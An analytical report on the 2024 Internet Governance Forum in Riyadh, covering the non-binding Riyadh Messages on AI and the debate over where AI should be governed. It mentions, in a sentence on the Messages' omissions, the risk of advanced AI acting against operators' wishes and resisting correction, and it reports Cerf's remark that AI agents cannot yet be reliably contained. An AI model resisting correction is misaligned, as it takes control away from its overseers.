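# The 2024 Riyadh Internet Governance Forum and its messages on AI governance

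## What the Forum is and what was at stake in Riyadh

The Internet Governance Forum (the Forum, or IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. It first met in Athens in 2006. The Saudi government hosted its nineteenth meeting in Riyadh from 15 to 19 December 2024, and artificial intelligence was a main theme. The best-known written result is the Riyadh Messages, a non-binding summary of points from the sessions. At the opening, the Saudi government also announced the Riyadh Declaration, its own statement on AI, which is not an outcome of the Forum.

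The Forum came out of an argument over who controls the internet's address system and was not created to discuss AI. Because of that argument, its participants can discuss almost anything but have no power to make decisions.

### A compromise in Tunis

The UN held its World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in two rounds, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The hardest question was who should oversee the domain name system, the directory that matches website names to numerical addresses. ICANN, a US-based non-profit, managed the directory under a contract with the US government, and other governments wanted a say in how it was run. Negotiators in Geneva did not settle this. A UN working group then proposed several forms of international oversight and a new discussion forum, but in Tunis governments could agree only on the forum.

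CircleID's *Notes from Tunis*, written about half an hour after negotiators settled the text, reported that the United States and ICANN kept control of the most important parts of the system "for now", while discussion continued under the UN with a surprisingly broad agenda. Willie Currie of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, thought the outcome reflected power, with the US government holding on to oversight of the internet as a strategic interest.

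The Tunis Agenda, which WSIS delegates adopted at the end of the second round, gives the Forum a twelve-item mandate. Most of the verbs in the mandate are mild, such as "discuss", "facilitate", "advise" and "contribute". The strongest item allows the Forum to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under paragraph 77, the Forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, and takes no part in the day-to-day running of the internet. It is to be a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process", so governments are free to ignore its conclusions.

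None of the twelve items mentions AI. The Forum discusses it as an emerging issue, and few people there seem to object. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a professor emeritus at the University of Aarhus and a former member of ICANN's board, argues in CircleID's *IGF 2024 in Riyadh* that the 2005 wording is flexible enough to cover another decade of new digital problems.

The Forum's supporters call it "multistakeholder", meaning open to governments, business, civil society and technical experts. In "multilateral" talks, by contrast, only governments negotiate. Anyone from the four groups can propose a session at the Forum, and a campaigner can question a minister from the floor. The Tunis text gives the groups less equal roles than they have in practice. Under paragraph 35, policy authority over the internet is "the sovereign right of States", business has its role in the technical and economic fields,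 and civil society matters "especially at community level". Another paragraph calls for a Forum that is both multilateral and multistakeholder, which suggests that the negotiators had not chosen between the two. At the Forum itself, participants share the discussion fairly equally, but governments keep authority over what happens afterwards.

### Who runs it and who pays

The UN Secretary-General convenes the Forum and appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, which builds the programme and had 40 members in 2024. For Riyadh this took most of a year. Public calls for themes and session proposals closed in January and May 2024 respectively, and the organisers then assessed more than 400 proposals, according to the IGF summary report on the meeting. The IGF Secretariat consists of the UN staff who run the Forum from Geneva. It prepares the annual meeting, assists the advisory group and coordinates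 work between meetings, as Digital Watch's *IGF established* explains. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) administers the Secretariat. Since 2022 the Secretary-General has also appointed a Leadership Panel of 15 senior figures to advise on strategy and raise the Forum's profile.

The host government pays most of the cost of the annual meeting, so Saudi Arabia was the main funder of the 2024 meeting. Voluntary donations fund the Secretariat, and UN DESA holds them in a trust fund outside the regular UN budget. The IGF's *Funding* page lists donors including the governments of Finland, Germany and Switzerland, the European Commission, ICANN, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Facebook.

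The weakness of this arrangement is that every year the Forum needs a government willing to pay. Kleinwächter, who considers the Forum a success, blames its failings largely on its small budget and complains that the biggest internet companies contribute only "minimal checks". He wants secure funding from many donors, so that no government or company can "buy" the Forum.

### Why the timing mattered

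In September 2024, three months before the Riyadh Forum, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), their agreement on digital policy. The last of its five objectives concerns the international governance of AI.

The Compact strengthened the Forum's position on internet policy but made it more awkward on AI. Member states recognised the Forum as the primary multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance, a phrase that Secretary-General António Guterres repeated in a video message to the Riyadh opening. They also promised two new AI bodies, an independent international scientific panel (the UN AI Panel) and a global dialogue on AI governance within the UN (the UN AI Dialogue). When delegates met in Riyadh, governments had committed themselves to these bodies but had not yet designed them. The first informal consultation took place on 17 January 2025, according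 to the timeline on the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* page, and the General Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies that August, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

The Forum's own future was also open. The General Assembly had renewed its mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten more in 2015, as the IGF page on the review sets out, and the second renewal ran only to the end of 2025. That year the Assembly would conduct WSIS+20, its review of the summit's results after twenty years, and would have to decide whether the Forum continued. By Kleinwächter's account, many voices in Riyadh wanted to treat renewal as a technicality, since the Compact had already endorsed the Forum, and feared that governments would use it as a "bargaining chip" in larger quarrels. Torgeir Micaelsen, a Norwegian state secretary, used the opening ceremony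 to argue that the Forum should remain the main global arena for such discussions after the review. (It got a permanent mandate in December 2025, as Kamau, in *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration*, reported.)

Nearly everyone with a stake in the Forum therefore had a reason to call the week a success. The official accounts are still useful, but their praise warrants some skepticism.

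### The programme

The organisers gave the meeting the title "Building Our Multistakeholder Digital Future" and divided it into four themes: innovation and risk in the digital space; peace, development and sustainability; human rights and inclusion; and the improvement of digital governance. AI had no theme to itself. There were 307 sessions, and about three quarters of them were of four kinds:

- 91 workshops, which members of the Forum's community organised
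- 51 events on the day before the official programme began
- 46 lightning talks, which are short prepared presentations
- 45 open forums, in which governments and international organisations present their work

Kleinwächter counts more than 30 sessions on AI, which would be roughly a tenth of the programme. They covered topics including ethics, regulation, biometrics, health, transport and weapons. This is one participant's count, and he does not say what he counted as an AI session. AI also came up in sessions with other titles, such as those on misinformation. Even so, the count suggests that Riyadh was a broad meeting rather than an AI summit. Connectivity, cybersecurity, human rights online and the coming WSIS+20 review took up much of the week.

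AI was more prominent in the special tracks than its one-tenth share suggests. The leaders' track drew 26 people of ministerial rank, and one of its five sessions was on transparency and explainability in AI (explainability is the ability to give a reason for what a system does). The youth track was entirely about governing AI and consisted of four workshops at regional forums during 2024 and a Global Youth Summit in Riyadh on AI in education. The young participants asked to help design the AI tools that schools use and called for clear rules to hold developers responsible when those tools fail.

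More than 90 members of parliament from over 35 countries took part in the parliamentary track, in Riyadh or online. Digital Watch's *Enhancing parliamentary skills for a thriving digital future* covers a session from the track on the training legislators need to deal with AI regulation and other subjects. In their joint statement, the parliamentarians said AI is "too important not to regulate" and too important to regulate badly. They called on parliaments to push their governments towards consensus on an international framework for AI and to seek more resources for the Forum.

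The ordinary sessions were more varied. The IGF (2024) programme for the day before the official opening included a presentation by the Council of Europe's deputy secretary general on its AI convention, and another IGF listing for that day includes a session on AI governance in the Arab region. Austria's government ran an open forum on autonomous weapons, titled "The Oppenheimer Moment", where diplomats and campaigners debated the case for a treaty. Kleinwächter believes this was the first Forum to discuss military AI. The Policy Network on AI, a volunteer group within the Forum that works between annual meetings, presented its yearly policy brief, which covered liability, environmental impact, labour, and how different countries' AI rules can work together.

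The host country emphasized unequal access to AI. In the opening speech, Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications and information technology, described the problem as one of unequal computing power, data and skills. Alswaha cited a worldwide gap of 63 gigawatts in computing capacity, a shortage of 10 million specialists, and 7.5 billion people at risk of being left behind, which the minister also put at eight people in ten. The last two figures are inconsistent, since 7.5 billion is more than nine in ten of the world's population. But the underlying complaint, that a handful of countries hold most of the means to build AI, is common among developing countries and recurred through the week.

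### How many people came

Published attendance figures for Riyadh differ by several thousand, mostly because the sources count different things. The IGF's summary report gives final figures of 11,749 people registered, 7,343 on site from 144 countries, and more than 2,800 online. Its total of 10,143 is the on-site figure plus 2,800. An earlier IGF version of the summary had slightly different provisional numbers. The UN (2024) reported more than 11,000 participants "in-person and online" in its closing press release. The Saudi government, in its foreword to the summary report, thanked "11,000 in-person participants from 170 countries".

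| Account | On site | Online | Total | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGF, final statistics | 7,343 | over 2,800 | 10,143 (11,749 registered) | 144 |
| IGF, provisional | 7,194 | over 2,800 | 11,853 registered | 144 |
| UN press release | not given | not given | over 11,000 | not given |
| Host's foreword | 11,000 | not given | not given | 170 |

The "11,000" figure most likely began as a count of registrations, since it is close to both registration figures and well above the number of people who attended in person. As a count of in-person attendance, the host's figure is about 50% higher than the UN's in the same document. The claim of 170 countries doesn't match the UN statistics either, because the IGF reports a share of about 75% of UN members, which is 144 countries. The safest summary is that a little over 7,300 people went to Riyadh and about 10,000 took part in some way. For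 64% of participants, it was their first Forum. Even online, 52% of attendance in the video meetings came from Saudi Arabia.

Three disputes have followed the meeting. The first is about what the Riyadh Messages are worth, given that they are not binding and many of their points on AI are very general. The second is about whether the international governance of AI should be handled by the new UN bodies, the Forum, or organisations that already have their own AI rules. The third is about whether the UN should have held an open debate on digital rights in Saudi Arabia at all, given the government's record on free expression.

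## What the Riyadh Messages say about AI and what they are worth

The Riyadh Messages are a 14-page list of 60 short statements, 21 of which mention AI. On its outputs page, the Internet Governance Forum calls them the "primary outcome" of the 2024 meeting. According to a disclaimer on the first page, they do not necessarily reflect the views of the UN Secretariat. They are not binding, so their value depends on how well they capture what people said in Riyadh and on whether AI policymakers use them.

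### How a message is made

Session organisers write down key takeaways and calls to action at the end of each session. The IGF Secretariat condenses these into draft messages, and also draws on reports from national and regional forums. It published the Internet Governance Forum's *Draft Riyadh IGF Messages* (2024), a list of 57 messages, on 19 December, the last day of the meeting. Anyone could send comments by email until 12 January 2025, and the Secretariat then issued a final list of 60. Delegates do not vote on the text.

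The Secretariat had to leave out almost everything said in the sessions. There were 307 sessions and 57 draft messages, so each message had to cover about five sessions on average, and staff probably wrote much of the draft while sessions were still running. The 24-day comment period included Christmas and the New Year. The introduction to the *Riyadh IGF Messages* says the Secretariat "curated" the draft but doesn't explain how staff chose among the takeaways.

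At the opening ceremony, Ivana Bartoletti, who is in charge of privacy and AI governance at the IT company Wipro, said that governing AI is not a "nice to have". According to the IGF summary report, Bartoletti asked for fair, accountable and transparent AI. Bartoletti said this meant that people should be able to find out how AI systems use their information, and that patients should know what the liability is if AI played a part in their prescription or operation.

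One of the messages opens with nearly the same sentence, so Bartoletti is probably its source, although the IGF does not credit individual speakers. The message then gives tools for balancing innovation and regulation the same importance as reducing risk. It adds that "overregulation" can hinder AI's benefits, though nobody should compromise on ethics, bias or privacy, so both supporters and opponents of strict AI laws could quote it. It omits the patient and the question of liability. Bartoletti argued that innovation needs trust, but the quoted remarks contain no warning about overregulation, so that warning presumably came from other sessions.

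### The messages on AI

Nine messages come under the heading "Governing artificial intelligence". In shortened form:

- Much work remains before AI is responsible, fair, safe and inclusive. It must uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law.
- The world needs trusted digital identity systems, which can use AI, biometrics and blockchain to verify who people are.
- AI governance is not a "nice to have", but overregulation can hold back AI's benefits.
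- The public should take part in AI governance nationally and locally, because copying international approaches without adapting them does not work in the long run. Open-source development combined with regulation helps to prevent AI monopolies.
- Accountability for harm requires attention to the whole life of an AI system, from development to use, and to everyone involved in it.
- Cooperation among governments, business, civil society and technical experts has to keep pace with the technology.
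- Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, makes human and machine work harder to tell apart. Making it accountable and transparent is urgent.
- AI crosses borders, so countries should avoid a patchwork of rules and cooperate on terminology, standards and statistics.
- Courses for future technologists should cover fairness in AI.

Few people at the Forum would object to most of this, partly because the messages leave the difficult choices open. For example, one message is against copying international approaches without adaptation, and another is against "regulatory fragmentation". Both can be right if countries agree on some basic standards and adapt the rest. But governments disagree about which rules should be common and which should be local, and the messages don't specify either.

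None of the nine AI messages contains a task for a named institution, a deadline or a target. The format allows specific requests, such as one elsewhere in the document for the UN Security Council to monitor telecommunications during conflicts. The message containing that request was not in the draft, so somebody apparently got it into the final text within a few weeks.

Twelve more messages mention AI under other themes, three of them about access. These three describe unequal access to AI as worsening the digital divide. They call for governments to fund access for underserved groups and for global cooperation on gaps in AI skills and computing capacity.

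Four of the Riyadh Messages concern AI in public services. They say AI could make governments, the media and courts more efficient, provided humans oversee it. They call "clear and unified standards" essential for AI safety, even though differences between sectors, cultures and legal systems make them hard to introduce. They advise governments to weigh the openness of open-source models against control over their own data, and courts to train judges and staff to understand AI tools. They also say that training AI on diverse, country-specific legal data can significantly reduce bias. Researchers could test this last claim, which is unusual among the AI messages.

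Two messages are on security. One presents AI and blockchain as ways to strengthen defences against cyberattacks, and the other recommends helping police and security agencies use AI to detect crimes and terrorism. The second proposal is contentious in many countries, and the message's only sentence on safeguards leaves it to members of parliament to ensure that the agencies respect human rights. The remaining three messages mention AI only in passing, in statements on cooperation and the Forum's own work.

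### Changes after the draft, and two "final" texts

After the comment period, the Secretariat added three messages, on video games, telecommunications in wartime and internet fragmentation. None mentions AI, so the number that do stayed at 21. But the Secretariat substantially changed three of the nine messages on governing AI.

| Subject | Draft | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Public participation | Involve the public nationally and locally; adapt international approaches | The same, plus open-source development and regulation as a check on AI monopolies |
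| Cooperation among stakeholders | Stakeholders "must also tackle specific risks associated with AI" | Tackling specific risks comes last in a list, after documenting the technology's potential benefits and discussing principles |
| AI across borders | Prevent fragmented regulation, break down silos, build trust | The same, plus shared terminology and standards, statistics, indices and indicators |

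The additions on monopolies and shared standards make the text a little more useful because they point to something governments could do, but the change on risk weakens it. The draft said that discussing principles was not enough and that stakeholders also had to deal with specific risks. The final version lists dealing with risks as one of several worthwhile activities and puts recognising AI's benefits first. The published text does not identify who asked for the change.

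Some other edits have a similar effect. A draft message on AI and cybersecurity said policymakers "must guarantee" ethical governance, which the final version changed to "need to ensure". In two other cybersecurity messages, the Secretariat added that governments and others should act "each in their respective roles and responsibilities". The phrase recalls the Tunis Agenda, which reserves policy authority for states.

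The Forum published two different versions of the Messages as final, which is a further problem for anyone quoting the ones on AI. The outputs page links to the separate Messages document but describes the Messages as part of the summary report. The version at the back of the IGF summary report is also labelled "final", but it has 58 messages and uses the draft wording of all three AI messages in the table. It includes some of the later edits on other subjects, such as the request to the Security Council. Someone probably copied the text into the report before the editing was finished.

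The Forum also issued the report, *IGF 2024 Summary*, in two accessible formats, a PDF and a Word copy. Both still have the draft AI wording, and the PDF prints two messages twice. Both also wrongly state that the Prime Minister of Japan opened the Riyadh meeting, presumably because staff reused the report on the 2023 meeting in Kyoto.

The separate document is the better one to cite, since it is the most complete version and the one the Forum offers in all six official UN languages. The mix-up also suggests that people don't read these texts very closely. If governments had negotiated the wording line by line, one of them would probably have noticed that its amendment was missing from the summary report.

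### What the Messages leave out

The Messages refer several times to the Global Digital Compact but never to its two planned AI bodies, the UN AI Panel and the UN AI Dialogue. They also omit autonomous weapons, although the Forum held a session on them. They do not mention loss of control, the possibility that advanced AI systems will act against their operators' wishes and resist correction. The closest they come is general support for human oversight and AI safety standards.

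Participants may still have thought these missing subjects important. A subject reaches the Messages only if session organisers include it in their takeaways and the Secretariat keeps it, so one good session on a difficult topic can easily be left out.

Three other omissions are harder to excuse, because a group within the Forum had spent most of the year working on these topics. The Messages do not contain the word "liability" or mention AI's effects on jobs and working conditions. The environmental messages are about the internet in general and do not mention the energy and materials that AI consumes.

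### The more specific brief

The group was the Policy Network on AI, whose 2024 brief is called *The AI Governance We Want*. In April 2024 the network set up a subgroup for each of its four topics (liability, the environment, labour and the interoperability of AI rules). It circulated drafts in October, held two online workshops on them and published the brief in December.

Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) observe that policymakers constantly call for accountability but rarely define how it would work. They propose using liability, meaning legal and financial responsibility for harm. Liability is flexible because courts can apply it to new kinds of harm without waiting for new regulations. But it is hard to assign, because AI systems are opaque and many parties contribute to them. If a diagnostic tool harms a patient, the fault may lie with whoever supplied the data,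 built the model or used it, and the patient may have no way of finding out which. Rules also differ between countries, so companies can choose the places with the most lenient ones.

They make four recommendations:

- Set up a Global AI Liability Task Force to develop principles that different legal systems can adapt.
- Write voluntary industry standards into liability rules, which would give companies a financial reason to follow them.
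- Study whether a "chain of responsibility" could clarify who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.
- Help developing countries build the legal and technical capacity to enforce such rules.

In their chapter on the environment, the Riyadh Messages argue that energy efficiency is too narrow a goal because generative AI uses resources at every stage, from computer hardware and cloud services to the finished application. They call on governments and international organisations to create standard measures covering all these stages. They also propose more reuse and recycling of hardware, and development aid for sustainable AI infrastructure in poorer countries. A less concrete recommendation is to apply "decolonial socio-technical foresight", which seems to mean that poorer countries should plan their own AI futures around local priorities.

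Six panellists discussed the brief in Riyadh on 17 December, and *AI Governance We Want* (2024), the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's report on the session, records their arguments. Jimena Viveros, a member of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, wanted criminal responsibility to apply throughout an AI system's life. Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian organisation IT for Change thought carefully written rules could make public some of what companies now keep as trade secrets. On labour, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, compared AI to electricity and the internet and called for lifelong learning. Meena Lysko, a South African consultant, raised the problem of child labour in the mines that supply AI's raw materials.

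The session's takeaways, in the same report, are much blander than the discussion. They omit the proposed task force and replace liability with a statement that transparency should come with accountability. They include a call for measures of AI's effects on labour and the environment, but the Messages do not. A request for "common standards and definitions" resembles the line in the Messages on shared terminology and standards, though nothing links the two directly.

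The Secretariat was responsible for only part of the loss of detail, because the session's own rapporteurs had already removed the brief's most distinctive proposals. The brief itself represents only the views of volunteers who had time to work on it (the liability chapter lists 20 drafters). It is more precise than the Messages because it had to reflect fewer people's opinions.

### The host's declaration

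The Riyadh Declaration is easy to confuse with the Riyadh Messages, especially since the Saudi government promoted it in a foreword to the UN's summary report. The foreword describes the declaration as a call for "inclusive, innovative, and impactful AI for all" and emphasizes AI's potential to expand digital access and literacy, create economic opportunity, improve public health and support environmental sustainability. It also calls the declaration a "roadmap" for partnerships and responsible AI development, but lists no obligations, dates or budget.

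The Messages and the declaration both address unequal access to AI, which was also the theme of the Saudi minister's speech. But the first message on AI also requires it to uphold human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, none of which appears in the government's description of its declaration. The Messages therefore reflect more than the host's priorities.

### Are the Messages worth anything?

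Part of the case for the Messages comes from their own text, which describes the Forum as a "pivotal agenda-setting platform" that often takes up issues before governments start to negotiate on them. The Forum was assessing its own importance shortly before its mandate came up for review, and the claim is not very convincing for AI in 2024. By the time delegates reached Riyadh, governments had already adopted the Compact, the EU had passed its AI Act and the Council of Europe had produced a treaty on AI.

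An earlier set of messages provides better evidence. The messages from the Forum's 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa included the suggestion that "a policy network on artificial intelligence could be considered". The Forum launched the network in May 2023 and has since renewed its one-year mandate twice, according to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). One sentence in the messages led to a new body and two long reports. But the suggestion was specific, and the Forum could carry it out without persuading any government. The closest equivalent in the Riyadh text is a recommendation for dedicated Forum tracks for judges and businesses. None of the nine messages on governing AI contains a request to the Forum that is as specific.

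Influence on governments is much harder to establish. In its summary report, the IGF expects the Messages to "broadly inform" the WSIS+20 review and the Compact, among other processes, but this is only a hope, and nobody has to respond to them. The parliamentarians who met in Riyadh at least requested a progress report on their own statement at the next Forum. Similar wording in later documents would not prove much either. The first draft of the WSIS+20 outcome, from August 2025, has a section on AI that emphasises training and research. The Messages also recommend more training, but so do the Compact and many other documents. Clear evidence would be a UN resolution or national AI policy that cites the Messages by name and, ideally, adopts a point that was not already common elsewhere.

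The session reports are a better record of opinion than the messages, as the report on the Policy Network's panel shows. This weakens the other argument for the messages, which is that they record a broad range of opinion, including the views of people who take no part in talks among governments. The messages do cover many topics, and outside comments can change them. But they do not attribute views to anyone, or distinguish a point that everyone in the room supported from one that a single panel made. When two messages seem to conflict, a reader cannot tell whether the participants disagreed.

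Critics can fairly say that the Messages are long, general and non-binding. The length matters because the intended readers are busy. In the foreword to the summary report, Li Junhua, the head of UN DESA, summed up the AI messages as an "urgent need for responsible, fair, and accountable AI development", and many officials will have read no further. The lack of binding force is a weaker objection, since the Forum has no power to bind anyone and its openness depends partly on not having that power.

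The Messages' most serious fault, their generality, is also the easiest to fix. The document links once to the full collection of session reports, but no individual message cites the sessions behind it. An official who wanted to know what "overregulation" meant, or who had warned against it, would have to search the reports of some 300 sessions. If the Secretariat added session references to each message, readers could use the 14-page document as an index to the arguments.

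## Where AI should be governed: the UN, the Forum or existing bodies

The Riyadh Messages call for international cooperation on AI but don't propose a place for it, though speakers at the meeting did. António Guterres wanted countries to work through the UN, because nearly all of them belong to it. Supporters of the Forum thought it already had a suitable mandate and the right mix of people. Officials from Japan, France and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, were more interested in making existing rules compatible. African speakers and the Saudi minister focused more on the computing power, data and skills that most countries lack.

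Many speakers held more than one of these views, so they disagreed mostly about priorities. These priorities matter because governments have limited time and money for AI diplomacy, and small governments have very little. Governments have since set up the two UN bodies they promised in the Compact, and the record so far gives some evidence about who was right.

### A seat for every country

In his opening video message, Guterres called the Compact's section on AI the "first truly universal agreement" on governing the technology (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2024- Day 1- Opening Ceremony*, 2024). He said it "brings all countries to the AI table" through the UN AI Panel and the UN AI Dialogue, and supports efforts to build AI capacity in developing countries.

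"Universal" is fair because all UN members could take part, but "agreement" is a bit generous. Governments had agreed to study AI together and talk about it, and none of the commitments Guterres listed is a rule about what AI developers may do. The better argument for the UN is that smaller groups write rules that affect everyone. The G7 has seven member countries and the OECD has 38, so most governments have no vote in either.

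In their full statement, included in the IGF summary report, the parliamentarians in Riyadh also called for consensus on AI "among UN Member States". They proposed a minimum code of ethics for new technologies, based on human rights, that every country could use. But they also invited parliaments to develop common rules within their regions, and backed the Forum as a key venue for discussion. They didn't specify what the international framework should contain or whether it should be binding, the questions on which governments disagree most.

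### The Forum's claim

The Compact endorses the Forum as the primary multistakeholder platform for internet governance, but this helps the Forum's case on AI only if AI counts as an internet issue. David Fairchild, a Canadian diplomat in Geneva, thought it did. Digital Watch's *WS #143 From WSIS to GDC* (2024) records him complaining at a Riyadh session that some governments remember only the part of the Tunis Agenda about internet governance and forget that the Forum may also take up wider digital policy.

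In the CircleID article, Kleinwächter also suggested basing a definition of AI governance on the Tunis definition of internet governance. Participants had argued over how AI governance differs from the governance of data, cyberspace or the internet. Kleinwächter saw no need for new vocabulary, because three elements of the Tunis definition apply to all of these. Governments, business, civil society and technical experts all take part, develop policy cooperatively, and deal with technical and political questions together.

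This would save governments a negotiation and make it harder for them to leave other groups out. It would not settle who decides when the groups disagree, which is likely to happen more often with AI. Engineers share an interest in a domain name system that works everywhere, whereas AI companies compete with each other and often oppose regulation. At the session with Fairchild, Anita Gurumurthy said that discussion among stakeholders can't break up a monopoly because that takes regulation, while a community network needs the state not to interfere.

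That session was meant to work out how governments could carry out the Compact without duplicating WSIS. The moderator, Anriette Esterhuysen, asked people to stand along an imaginary line according to how far they agreed with statements, one of which was that the Compact gave the Forum exactly the agenda it needed. Justin Fair of the US State Department stood near the middle and called the Compact fairly good but imperfect. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, asked where the money for the Forum was.

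Cancio compared the WSIS system to a Swiss Army knife whose blades include the work of UN agencies, the yearly reviews of progress and the Forum, which is meant to spot new issues in open discussion. Cancio argued that it is better to sharpen a blunt blade than to buy a second knife and then spend time deciding which one to use. Gitanjali Sah of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, agreed that the existing mechanisms were enough. Nigel Cassimire of the Caribbean Telecommunications Union suggested that the Forum develop targets for carrying out the Compact.

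The Messages reflect this preference for existing structures, and at least one organisation used them to argue for it. In a January 2025 statement, Global Partners Digital (2025) quoted the message that the Compact should strengthen and align with WSIS and the Forum. This is modest evidence that people in the field read the Messages, although it comes from a civil society group, not a government.

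Fairchild was more worried than Cancio. According to Fairchild, some governments had worked to undermine the Forum during the talks on the Compact, and about six weeks after the Compact was adopted, the G77, a large bloc of developing countries, called a vote on removing the word "primary" from a UN resolution's description of the Forum. This account comes from one diplomat, whose government opposed those efforts. If it's accurate, the Compact's endorsement of the Forum was weaker than the Forum's supporters in Riyadh believed.

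Amrita Choudhury, a civil society representative from India, defended the Forum by pointing to its Policy Network on AI, but asked whether governments ever see the network's reports. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and chair of the Forum's Leadership Panel, raised a similar concern at the closing ceremony, saying the Forum had to earn a permanent place in the UN by producing more concrete results (Digital Watch, *Closing Ceremony*, 2024).

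### Making existing rules compatible

By December 2024 there were already many AI rules and principles. In Riyadh the EU presented its AI Act, the Council of Europe its AI convention, UNESCO its recommendation on ethics and the G7 its Hiroshima Process, which includes a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Yoichi Iida, a senior Japanese official who had worked on the Hiroshima Process, moderated a session on how these efforts relate to each other.

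Melinda Claybaugh of Meta thought governments had made real progress towards a common approach to AI safety, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #26 High-level review of AI governance from Inter-governmental P* (2024). But Claybaugh said that experts were holding separate conversations about privacy, copyright, industry standards and the everyday AI systems that help to make decisions about people, and that these conversations often didn't connect.

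Claybaugh also wanted rules to distinguish between the company that builds a model and those that adapt or use it. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so it could not see or control most of their uses. The distinction is reasonable, but it suits Meta because it would move some responsibility for harm to other companies.

Audrey Plonk of the OECD offered a practical solution, a common format in which companies could report publicly on how they follow the Hiroshima code. The OECD was finishing the format and had mapped it onto other codes of conduct. Plonk said it would allow an "apples-to-apples" comparison and turn voluntary promises into something more than "nice words on paper" (Internet Governance Forum, 2024, captions). This is one of the more useful ideas from the meeting because it doesn't require governments to agree on a single law. Its weakness is that reporting is optional,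 and companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to opt out.

Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, valued the OECD's work but said the world also needed a "universal conversation". He warned that fragmented governance would lead countries to compete to have the weakest rules. He also observed that international organisations were competing to lead on AI. France was adding to that competition, and Verdier used the session to promote the Paris AI summit of February 2025, for which the organisers expected around 80 heads of state and government.

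Rules can also converge when one large market passes a law that companies then follow everywhere. Digital Watch's *IGF Daily Summary for Tuesday, 17 December 2024* (2024) reports that in a poll at one Riyadh session, 55% of participants expected the EU's AI Act to become a global standard in this way. The poll covered only people at that session, but if the majority were right, countries outside the EU would get common rules without having had any say in them, which is the outcome that supporters of the UN most want to avoid.

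### Computing power, data and skills

Thelma Quaye of Smart Africa, which works with African governments and companies on digital technology, told Iida's session that the whole of Africa had as many data centres as Ireland. Africa has about 1.4 billion people. Africans mostly use other countries' infrastructure, which Quaye thought reduced their sovereignty. Quaye also wanted more training and more African data, citing imported AI tools that reject loan applicants because of their race or gender.

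Levy Syanseke, a youth representative from Zambia, said a shortage of infrastructure limits regulation. African governments pass data protection laws, but these are hard to apply because companies store most of the data abroad. On this view, a poor country can sign an international framework and still be unable to enforce it.

Alswaha, the Saudi minister, argued in the opening speech that AI models improve with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so countries without these inputs fall further behind. Alswaha wanted a governance model that would close these gaps, and described Saudi plans to build very large computing centres with Google and the chip companies Groq and SambaNova.

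Alswaha and Quaye agreed on the problem but not entirely on the solution. Saudi Arabia wanted to supply computing power to other countries and promised to respect their sovereignty, while Quaye wanted the data kept within African jurisdictions. Renting computing power from Saudi Arabia could make African countries less dependent on American companies, but they would still depend on a foreign supplier.

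### The special case of weapons

Austria's session on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human control, showed how much the choice of venue matters. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #73 The Need for Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024) reports that Gregor Schusterschitz, an Austrian ambassador, wanted binding rules by 2026. Large majorities in the General Assembly had supported two resolutions that Austria proposed on the subject, but governments had still not agreed to start negotiating a treaty.

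Ernst Noorman, a Dutch ambassador, defended the slower route, an expert group under an existing weapons convention with 127 member countries. Noorman admitted that including all the big military powers makes the group's discussions harder, but argued that it would also make any agreement much more effective. That seems right for weapons, because a majority of the General Assembly can pass a resolution over the objections of military powers but can't make them give up a weapon.

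Noorman was also wary of the session title's comparison of AI to nuclear arms, and Cerf agreed. Cerf said that AI has already spread almost everywhere and that nobody yet knows how to contain AI agents reliably, so governments could end up with a policy they have no technical means to enforce.

Jimena Viveros questioned the distinction between military and civilian AI. Police, border guards, mercenaries and organised criminals can all use the same technology as armies. Viveros had served on Guterres's advisory body on AI, whose members struggled to decide whether to cover military uses, and eventually covered them.

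Governments later chose the opposite for the new UN bodies, excluding military AI from their work. In a June 2025 draft of the bodies' terms, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the opening paragraph limited the scope only by describing the Compact as covering the "non-military domain". The next draft stated that the resolution itself did not cover military AI. In the final text, governments extended the exclusion to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.

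The Forum has no such restriction. The organisers returned to autonomous weapons at the 2025 meeting in Norway (Internet Governance Forum, *IGF 2025 Open Forum #79 A Oppenheimer Moment*, 2025). Since the Forum can't bind anyone, governments have less reason to keep difficult topics out of it.

### What governments decided

The UN General Assembly adopted the final terms on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No government asked for a vote, according to the Assembly's record.

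The UN AI Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Their main job is to write a yearly report summarising research on AI's opportunities and risks. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger but should not tell governments which law to pass.

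The UN AI Dialogue resembles the Forum in some ways, since it is a yearly meeting that is open to non-governmental groups.

| | UN AI Dialogue | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to two days a year | Five days in Riyadh |
| Written result | A summary by the two co-chairs | Messages by the Secretariat |
| Negotiation | Governments are to agree "common understandings" on priorities, starting with the 2027 meeting | None |
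| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary donations | The host government and voluntary donations |
| Future | The Assembly may reconsider it in the session that opens in September 2027 | Permanent mandate since December 2025 |

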